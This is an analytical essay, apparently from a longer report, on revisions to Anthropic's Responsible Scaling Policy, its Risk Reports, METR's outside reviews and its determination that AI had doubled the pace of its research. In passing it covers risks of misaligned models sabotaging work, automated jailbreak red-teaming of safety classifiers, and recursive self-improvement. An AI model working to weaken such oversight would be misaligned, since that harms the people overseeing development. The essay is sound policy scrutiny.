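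The Opus 4 results support this, but the old policy already covered ambiguous results with the precautionary rule that Anthropic followed in May 2025. The ambiguity undermined the hope that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Karnofsky expects a long period in which nobody can show that the risk is low or convince a wide audience that it is high. He thinks a company that paused during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm. This is a good argument against pausing as a way to warn others, but a weaker one against pausing to avoid the danger itself, since a model can be dangerous before anyone can prove it.

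The second reason was slow government action. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require published safety frameworks, but Anthropic saw little progress in Washington, where the emphasis had moved to competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky concedes that this was already well known by February 2026 and says that it didn't prompt the change. Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing for it harder than it was. The company has since done more. In July it counted its Advanced AI Framework as the set of policy proposals it had promised, and in October it set a goal of either publishing options for governments to address the speed of AI development or explaining why it had decided not to.

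Anthropic's third reason was that one company might be unable to build the higher-level safeguards alone. As an example, it cited a RAND report, according to which SL5, the top security level, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. But version 3.0 recommends SL4 for the thresholds in question, so the example concerns a harder problem than the one Anthropic faced. Karnofsky's estimate of how long state-proof security would take is more relevant. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, agrees with Karnofsky on this. Habryka says he told Anthropic's staff for years that the level 4 security goal was unachievable, and that they dismissed him.

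The old policy was written for the case in which safeguards fall behind. Being unable to build them in time without pausing is therefore an objection to the policy only if pausing would do more harm than good. Anthropic thinks it would, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

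That is a serious argument, and the escape clause already allowed for part of it. The clause applied only if a rival had reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is now willing to reach a threshold first.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke the clause. He decided against it because staff would have had two conflicting plans, only one of them realistic. He also expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody, and that other developers would learn they can drop a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. The first reason doesn't seem decisive, since plenty of organisations have both a work plan and a limit they won't exceed. The second may be right, but other developers could have learned much the same lesson from Anthropic replacing its commitment.

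### Whether the pause was a promise

In a LessWrong reply to Karnofsky, Habryka complained mainly about what Anthropic staff had told people. He writes that on more than a dozen occasions employees told him that the policy "binds them to a mast" and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. As an example, he quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's reply to someone who had complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read the policy.

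Hubinger has replied that he was describing where the lines were and never said they wouldn't move. Drake Thomas, another employee, agrees that the quotation is a poor example but accepts the broader charge. He says that much of the 2023 text, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that he was among those who showed poor judgement. Karnofsky, who wasn't at the company in 2023, also says Anthropic is responsible for the impression.

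Anthropic's own documents are better evidence of what it promised than anyone's memory of conversations. It told a government that it had made a "commitment to pause", and later called its rule on safeguards its core commitment. But it had always reserved the right to amend the policy. So it made a real promise that it was known to be able to change, and in 2023 its right to do so looked much more limited than it proved to be.

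Some people made decisions based on the pause commitment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who works on AI risk, accused Anthropic and its staff of using it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas expects that it was used to dismiss critics and says the policy "definitely played some role" in recruitment. He disputes the accusation about voluntary commitments, because their aim was to get similar rules into law.

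Hardly anyone in this debate wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, given what the company is trying to do. He and Zvi still want Anthropic to lose trust for breaking its word. Karnofsky wants readers to judge each revision on its merits, which leaves little room for such a penalty. But anger at broken promises was the main thing enforcing these commitments, and if observers had withheld it, every later commitment would have been easier to break.

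Anthropic's best defence is that it made the change openly. It says that it could have defined levels 4 and 5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It did have that option, because the level 4 safeguards had not yet been written, and perhaps few outsiders would have noticed. Williams and Freund prefer the open change, and so does Zvi, who considers it more honest than quietly breaking the commitment later or rewriting it just before a release. It also compares well with Anthropic's narrowing of a security standard eight days before it released Opus 4.

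The timing was better than in that case but not ideal. No model was known to have reached level 4, but two weeks earlier Anthropic had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out the lower of its thresholds for automated AI research, so its staff could guess what was coming. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and drafts close to the final text had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. Outsiders first saw the text on the day it took effect. Anthropic published no marked-up copy, though one would have been hard to read after a complete rewrite. Version 3.0 also lets Anthropic publish changes on the day they take effect, whereas version 2.2 required it to update the public text "before any changes take effect".

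Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but feared that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow slowly without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

### The terms on competitors

Appendix A of version 3.0 keeps a conditional form of the pause. It describes three situations, two of which depend on "highly capable" models, roughly those that meet the company's threshold for automated AI research.

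If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' overall level of safety, and will delay until it does.

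Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up if a single competitor adopts a safeguard clearly better than its own and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay anything. Williams and Freund value this promise to catch up because it rewards companies that improve.

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and one careless rival is three months behind. The first promise wouldn't apply because Anthropic isn't safely in the lead, and the second wouldn't apply because the rival has no strong safety argument. The third requires no delay. Nothing in the appendix would therefore require Anthropic to delay in the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

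Even in the other situations, Anthropic decides whether the evidence is clear enough, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. Karnofsky sees the appendix as a way to signal intentions and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. He thinks a stricter rule, such as pausing unless rivals prove they are careful, could commit the company to a major sacrifice that nobody thinks is a good idea.

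### Risk Reports and their reviewers

Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to relieve the pressure he felt under the old policy to find that models fell short of a threshold, because a finding of high risk no longer triggers a penalty. (He doesn't believe that Anthropic actually made any unreasonable calls.)

Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that contractors had worked without its main biological safeguard. This offers some support, since the admission would have been more awkward under a policy that made safeguards a condition of release.

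The weakness is that Anthropic writes the reports itself. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't judge whether to agree with it. The company's executives, its board and the Trust decide whether the redactions are significant.

When a review does happen, neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals can't have close personal ties to its staff. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their opinion, including any complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. But they receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and then have 30 days to comment, so their opinion, which isn't binding, may come after the company has acted.

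Karnofsky attributes the high bar to a lack of experience and of suitable reviewers. Many of the obvious candidates are nonprofits that might hope for donations from Anthropic's employees. He admits that the requirement should ideally start at a lower level of capability, and says the high bar partly reflects a lack of time to refine the requirement.

Anthropic sought a review of its first Risk Report before it had to. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers one part of the report, in which Anthropic used a survey about how staff used its model as evidence that the risk was limited. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood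 on 27 April and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so the criticism seems to have had some effect. But by then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered.

In version 3.2, on 29 April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. This is the most useful change to the review rules so far because someone other than the executives can now start a review, though the Trust had the chance to do so in August and did not.

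### The roadmap's record

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists completed, altered and abandoned roadmap goals in their original wording, which makes the roadmap easier to check than most company promises. The table combines this archive with the roadmap, which Anthropic last updated on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; logged on 2 April |
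| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| First phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | Mostly met |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met; project renamed |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July; partly met; retired on 19 October |
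| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Publish a proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Added in October; open |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Publish a framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Added in October; open |
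| Improve security across the board | 1 July 2027 | Widened in October; open |

Anthropic's goal for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, shows how the company grades itself. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. In February it promised an internal method for attacking its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that would match or exceed "the current collective abilities" of all the bounty's participants. It said it would test this by reporting whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs. It was moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027.

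It then tested its automated system against bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons with the best human attacks and tied the other. The company marked the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

The comparisons overlap because they use the same eight questions three times. But even if only the questions count as independent, a system that was just as good as the best human would come out ahead on all eight about once in 256 tries (0.5^8), so luck is an unlikely explanation.

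It is less clear whether this is what Anthropic promised. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic reported results only for biological ones. It also compared the best attacks, whereas "collective" and "in aggregate" could refer to everything the outsiders found. Suppose the system finds one strong attack that works everywhere, while the outsiders find forty weaker ones. The system would win every comparison of best attacks, but Anthropic could fix the weakness it found and still have forty others. The public evidence so far is a single paragraph, with a longer post planned. Anthropic clearly passed if the measure is the strength of the best attacks, but it chose a favorable reading of a loosely worded test, and no outsider judged the result.

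The security projects went less smoothly. Ten days before the first phase of the mock environment was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to move staff to broader security work it considered more valuable. By then it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built test environments and planned to run some models in isolated ones soon, so keeping the goal seems to have been worthwhile. It had largely left out the physical security the project was supposed to include. In the other project, it built a working prototype and then changed the name from "provable inference" to the broader "inference verification".

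One change of date corrected an error. In May, Anthropic's roadmap gave 15 September as one of the deadlines for these projects. In July the company changed it to 30 September and called the earlier date a typo, which readers can confirm because the log entry from May already had the later date.

The data retention goal was small, and Anthropic met it on time. It had promised to follow the report by either setting a new goal or announcing that it wouldn't set one. It announced that it wouldn't, explaining that other internal processes would keep the work moving. That may be true, but Anthropic had introduced the roadmap on the theory that public deadlines help get such work done.

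Anthropic did worst on its goal for Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In February it promised to update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed this to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text, so the 90 days now start later. It called the change a clarification. It had also promised to check a sample of its training data against the constitution, and to thoroughly test its methods for assessing alignment (whether a model behaves as intended), probably by trying them on deliberately misaligned models. In October, 18 days after the target date, it reported that the data check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so it no longer ran the check routinely. It had tested its assessment methods less extensively than it intended.

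Anthropic retired the whole goal while it considers which alignment goals would work best, and kept only the 90-day promise. Dropping a redundant check may be sensible, but Anthropic gave no reason for the shortfall in testing, and it had said it would "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious just because it couldn't carry them out. Alignment, one of the four areas the roadmap is meant to cover, has had no dated goal since 19 October.

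## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's promises about what it will do if it is ahead of its competitors depend on its threshold for automated AI research. On 10 November 2026, the company disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met that threshold. It had reworded the threshold several times in the previous two years and had dropped the security requirement that used to come with it.

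The threshold exists because safety work takes time. A developer has to test each model, build safeguards and give outsiders a chance to react. If models do much of the research that produces their successors, the developer could go from a fairly safe model to a dangerous one before finishing any of these steps.

### How the wording changed

Under version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, a model would meet the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely or dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. The second condition would be met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the second condition required growth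 of about 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year.

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic split these two abilities into separate thresholds. A model that could replace the entry-level researcher would need level 3 security and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. A model that could dramatically accelerate progress would need at least level 4 security. When Anthropic announced the 2024 policy, it had said the combined threshold might require level 4 or higher. The split therefore applied the lower requirement to the threshold that was easier to reach, seven weeks before the company released Claude Opus 4. It makes sense to treat the two abilities differently, since a model that does a junior researcher's work is far less capable than one that doubles the pace of the field. But Anthropic described the change as a minor clarification and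 published no marked-up copy.

| Version | In force from | What meets the threshold | Models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replacing an entry-level researcher, or two average years' growth in effective compute in one | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | The same two tests, as separate levels | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 AI progress in one | Claude Opus 4.6, already released |
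| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | The same, but explicitly progress in overall capabilities | Claude Mythos Preview, the same month |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | The models of 15 July, which the August Risk Report assessed |

Version 3.0 dropped the entry-level researcher from the threshold and kept the test of acceleration. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the entry-level test, but said that ruling it out was becoming very hard and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". So the company dropped a criterion just as it was losing the ability to show that its models fell short of it. This mattered less in practice than it might have, because Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude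 Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 that covered much of what the threshold would have required. The Risk Reports also kept a separate category for the risk of a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company raised its rating for that category from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) resolved an ambiguity in the phrase "doubling the rate of progress". Readers had pointed out that it could mean doubling how fast AI improves overall or doubling how much each researcher gets done. Anthropic chose the first meaning and maintained that the substance had not changed. But under the second, it would arguably have met the threshold before it wrote the new policy, because its heaviest users had already reported, on average, that the previous autumn's model at least doubled their output.

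The change seems to be a real clarification, because the first reading is the one that fits the 2024 text, which measured the growth of effective compute and didn't mention productivity. Anthropic also published a marked-up copy with the change. The timing looks bad, though, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, by far its most capable model until then, the same month.

Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.2 and 3.3 mention no change to this threshold, but the baseline had changed by version 3.4. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a test with two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. A substantial part of the speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in computing power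 or other inputs.

The new baseline probably made the threshold harder to meet, because the fastest pace in a period can't be lower than the average for that period. It is also easier to use, since nobody can run a model from 2018 on most of today's benchmarks. But the second part of the test requires only a plausible cause, which is a low standard of proof.

### Saturated tests and a survey of staff

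At first Anthropic gave its models tasks taken from AI research, such as making training code run faster, and compared the results with what a skilled person could do in several hours. *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong post, quotes a critic who noticed that by Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, all of these tests were close to saturation, meaning that the model scored near the maximum. A saturated test can't distinguish a model that barely passes from one that is far better, so it can't show that a model is safely below a threshold.

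The critic also noted that Anthropic had offered little other evidence against an imminent acceleration. In the same system card, heavy users of the model estimated that it multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three. The critic suspected that these estimates were inflated, and METR had found in an earlier trial that software developers overestimated how much AI helped them.

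For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on its staff's opinions. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none thought it could. Some had at first rated this as likely, but when Anthropic followed up, it found that they had either had an easier standard in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection.

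That explanation may well be true, but the method is still biased, because following up only on the worrying answers can only lower their number. If some employees misread the question in each direction, going back to everyone who said "yes" corrects the false alarms but not the false reassurances. Employees may also take a second round of questions as a hint about the answer their employer expects. Anthropic could have avoided this by deciding beforehand to interview all 16.

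The first Risk Report, in February 2026, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR reviewed that argument and did not think the report adequately supported it. METR found weaknesses in the staff survey and also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer hardly matters statistically, but the mistake made the result look more reassuring and was easy to catch in such a small survey.

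METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had argued mainly about full automation and overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. This was a strange omission, because Anthropic's own threshold concerned acceleration. METR recommended larger, more finely graded surveys and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 was automating a major field of research. So Anthropic was right about the risk, but readers of its report had no good way of knowing that. Much of the remaining evidence was private. In its updated review, METR lists Anthropic's research tests and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration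 among the unpublished material the report relied on.

### Measuring the pace directly

After the task-based tests became saturated, Anthropic turned to the trend in scores across its models. It uses AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic fits a line through the scores of its best models over time, fits another through the recent ones, and divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of two means that capabilities are improving twice as fast.

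One exceptional model can make a trend appear to have changed. Anthropic's scores through Opus 4.6 had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview then scored about 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 followed, only about one point above the trend, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score neither confirmed nor refuted a lasting change at the frontier. More models were needed to tell, and each one takes months to arrive.

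This delay is a serious flaw in an early alert. If the pace doubles today and a company needs a year of new models to be sure, it will have gone through two years' worth of progress at the old pace before the alert comes. Anthropic's wording partly addresses this by counting a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. The 2024 text also counted projected growth.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling output

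If AI let every researcher at a company get twice as much done, the company's models wouldn't improve twice as fast. Some of the improvement comes from larger training runs, which don't depend on how quickly researchers work. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so they would spend more of their time waiting for it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic, estimates how large the difference is. Write *c* for the yearly growth in capabilities from larger training runs and *s* for the growth from better methods, both on a logarithmic scale so that they can be added. Total growth is *c* + *s*. To double the total while *c* stays the same, *s* has to rise to *c* + 2*s*, which is

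2 + *c*/*s*

times its old value. That is three times if the two sources contribute equally, and two and a half times if better methods contribute twice as much as larger runs. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because she is unsure how large the speed-up at Anthropic is and how much of it comes from AI.

She then assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally for finding better methods. In the simple economic model she uses, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast to make discoveries two to three times as fast. She thinks the required speed-up may be about tenfold after several months at the higher pace, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

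Under the same assumptions, if AI doubles what researchers can do, better methods arrive about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The April clarification therefore mattered a lot, because a company could meet the threshold on one reading and be far from it on the other.

When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that a true fourfold speed-up would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is close to the threshold but below it. Cotra's assumptions give 1.5 to 1.7. The post mainly argued that the fourfold figure was very unlikely to be true in the relevant sense, that AI helps as much as if employees did everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

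Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, every model he tried showed coding agents alone more than doubling a researcher's output. Not all of his colleagues agreed, but by then few people doubted that AI was speeding up research. The dispute was about whether the extra work made the next model arrive twice as fast.

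### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covered the period up to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude now produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. The company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It still rated the risk from automated research as "low".

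METR received a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private one, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private text to calculate the speed-up implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

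METR is right about this. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. The public sentence placed the best estimate below the threshold but omitted that the threshold was in the middle of the range of uncertainty. Under the example rule in METR's testing protocol, a developer would have had to gather more evidence or assume it was over the threshold. Anthropic's previous policy, which required it to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, would have had much the same effect.

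Anthropic's wording was accurate, it told the reviewers about its doubts, and it expected its estimate to be on the high side. But most readers would take "not yet" to mean that Anthropic had measured the pace and found it still below the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by that date, although most of the researchers involved leaned against this view. These judgements are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. A doubled pace means that dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than people have planned for, but it does no harm in itself.

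METR's review came twelve weeks after the report, as part of a larger study of Anthropic. Until then, the public had only the company's word. Zvi, who read the report in August, complained that in several places Anthropic conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

### METR's assessment of October 2026

On the same day, METR published the larger study. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

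Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

On AECI, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

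The choice of comparison matters as much as the statistics. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. The baseline should exclude that stretch, because the policy compares the present with the *fastest* sustained earlier pace. However, the newest unreleased models continued the steeper trend, so Mythos Preview no longer looked like a single jump.

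METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Anthropic's second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, so these figures nearly meet the threshold. If AI had to double the pace by itself, the company would be further below it.

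In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff reported a larger effect, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. Cotra noticed that the figure is close to the tenfold speed-up she thinks is now needed to double progress, and she read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her calculation depends on several rough assumptions and a poll of self-reports, so the match between the two figures may be a coincidence.

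These figures don't show whether the pace has doubled, so whoever had the burden of proof would fail to meet it, whether that was Anthropic showing that the speedup was below a factor of two or someone else showing that it was above. When a quantity is this hard to measure, the criterion needs a rule, set beforehand, about who has that burden. Anthropic had such a rule until February 2026.

### What Anthropic redacted

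Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence it could not discuss. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

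The public can follow the argument about AECI in detail, but the redactions largely remove METR's reasons for attributing most of the recent acceleration to AI, as Cotra points out, and its analysis of what might slow things down. Outsiders can therefore partly check the first half of the threshold but can hardly check the second.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the material had commercial value and that rivals could learn from it how to speed up. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the risk the threshold is meant to address, though it is also convenient for Anthropic because the same details are worth a great deal to the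 company.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn do the same.) He praised Anthropic for allowing the study and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company so that at least some outsiders could read the full text. This would address the worry about competitors if Congress could keep the contents secret.

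He was surprised mainly that others were surprised. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and then at about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. The estimates used somewhat different data, but anyone who followed the system cards could see them approaching two.

### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement, which a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic then amended the statement twice in quick succession, disclosing more about the threshold than it had in its safety documents.

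The first version did not warn that the company was close. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop". He takes this to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. On that reading, investors learned that the company was trying to bring about something close to what its safety policy treats as a warning sign.

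The first amendment came on 2 November. Rijo (2026) compared the two texts in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* and found a new passage among the risk factors. According to that passage, internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. METR's two documents followed three days later. Anthropic must have known roughly what was in them, since it had made the redactions.

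On 10 November, in the second amendment, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

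METR's was the only new measurement made public between 2 and 10 November. Anthropic may have had new internal results, or it may have decided that "imminently" was no longer an honest description of something it already expected. Either way, it resolved the doubt against itself. It could have cited the lower half of METR's interval, or the 1.4 figure for all developers, and kept writing "not yet".

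When a company offers shares in the United States, investors can sue if its registration statement contains a materially false claim or omits something material, and its directors and underwriters can also be liable. Lawyers therefore tend to include more warnings than strictly necessary. A safety report creates the opposite incentive, since a finding of low risk makes it easier for the company to carry on. This may explain why Anthropic made a clearer statement to investors in November than in its Risk Report in August, though the evidence had also grown stronger by then.

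The filings also worked well as a dated record. The regulator keeps every version, so Rijo and others could compare the texts within hours. But a company goes public only once, and its lawyers write the risk factors to protect it from investors, who may care about different dangers than other people do. A developer that stays private doesn't have to make these filings.

### A threshold with no fixed consequence

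Under the policy in force until February 2026, a model able to accelerate research this much would have required at least level 4 security, and Anthropic would have had to stop if it couldn't provide that or an equivalent. Under the current policy, the determination did not require Anthropic to pause training, delay a release or add a particular safeguard. A week later, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and continued with the share sale.

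Other parts of the policy might still have consequences. Anthropic's promise to delay applies when it has a highly capable model or soon will, and a determination based on future models seems to meet that condition. But Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor is close. The policy also requires an outside review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model. A review should therefore be compulsory if Anthropic's next report on its research is redacted as heavily as METR's study was, and if Anthropic accepts that one of its existing models is highly capable. Its statement about Mythos 5.2 still allows it to say that none is yet.

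When version 3.0 of the policy came out, Mowshowitz described flexibility as its fundamental design principle and expected it to have only some influence on what Anthropic does. The November determination fits this description. Anthropic monitored the criterion for two years, gave an evaluator access to its records and then concluded that it had met the criterion, but what it had to do next was still up to the company.

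Anthropic responds that stopping on its own would do little good. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was willing in its first filing to bring in embedded outside evaluators on its own, but wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

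Karnofsky had predicted that a company would assess itself more honestly once a bad result no longer carried a penalty. The determination supports his prediction, since Anthropic declared the threshold met on evidence it could easily have called inconclusive. The August report is a counterexample, because the penalty had been gone for six months and Anthropic still told the public that the threshold had not yet been met, while privately calling it plausible that this had happened.

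Besides supporting honest reporting, an early alert is supposed to give a company time to respond. Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound as better models speed up research further. Her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. That extrapolation may be badly wrong, but a company that takes the possibility seriously would want to decide beforehand what it will do. The closest thing Anthropic has to a dated response is a framework on the pace of AI development, which it promised in October, before the determination, and plans to publish by 15 January 2027.

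## OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold and the release of Astra

When Anthropic met its threshold for automated AI research, its policy let the company decide what to do next. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its thresholds, was more definite. It required OpenAI to halt development of any model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities until it had specified the safeguards such a model needs. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that a coming model, Astra, might have those abilities, and it released Astra 27 days later.

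### The release rule of December 2023

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. It rated the risk both without safeguards and with them. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

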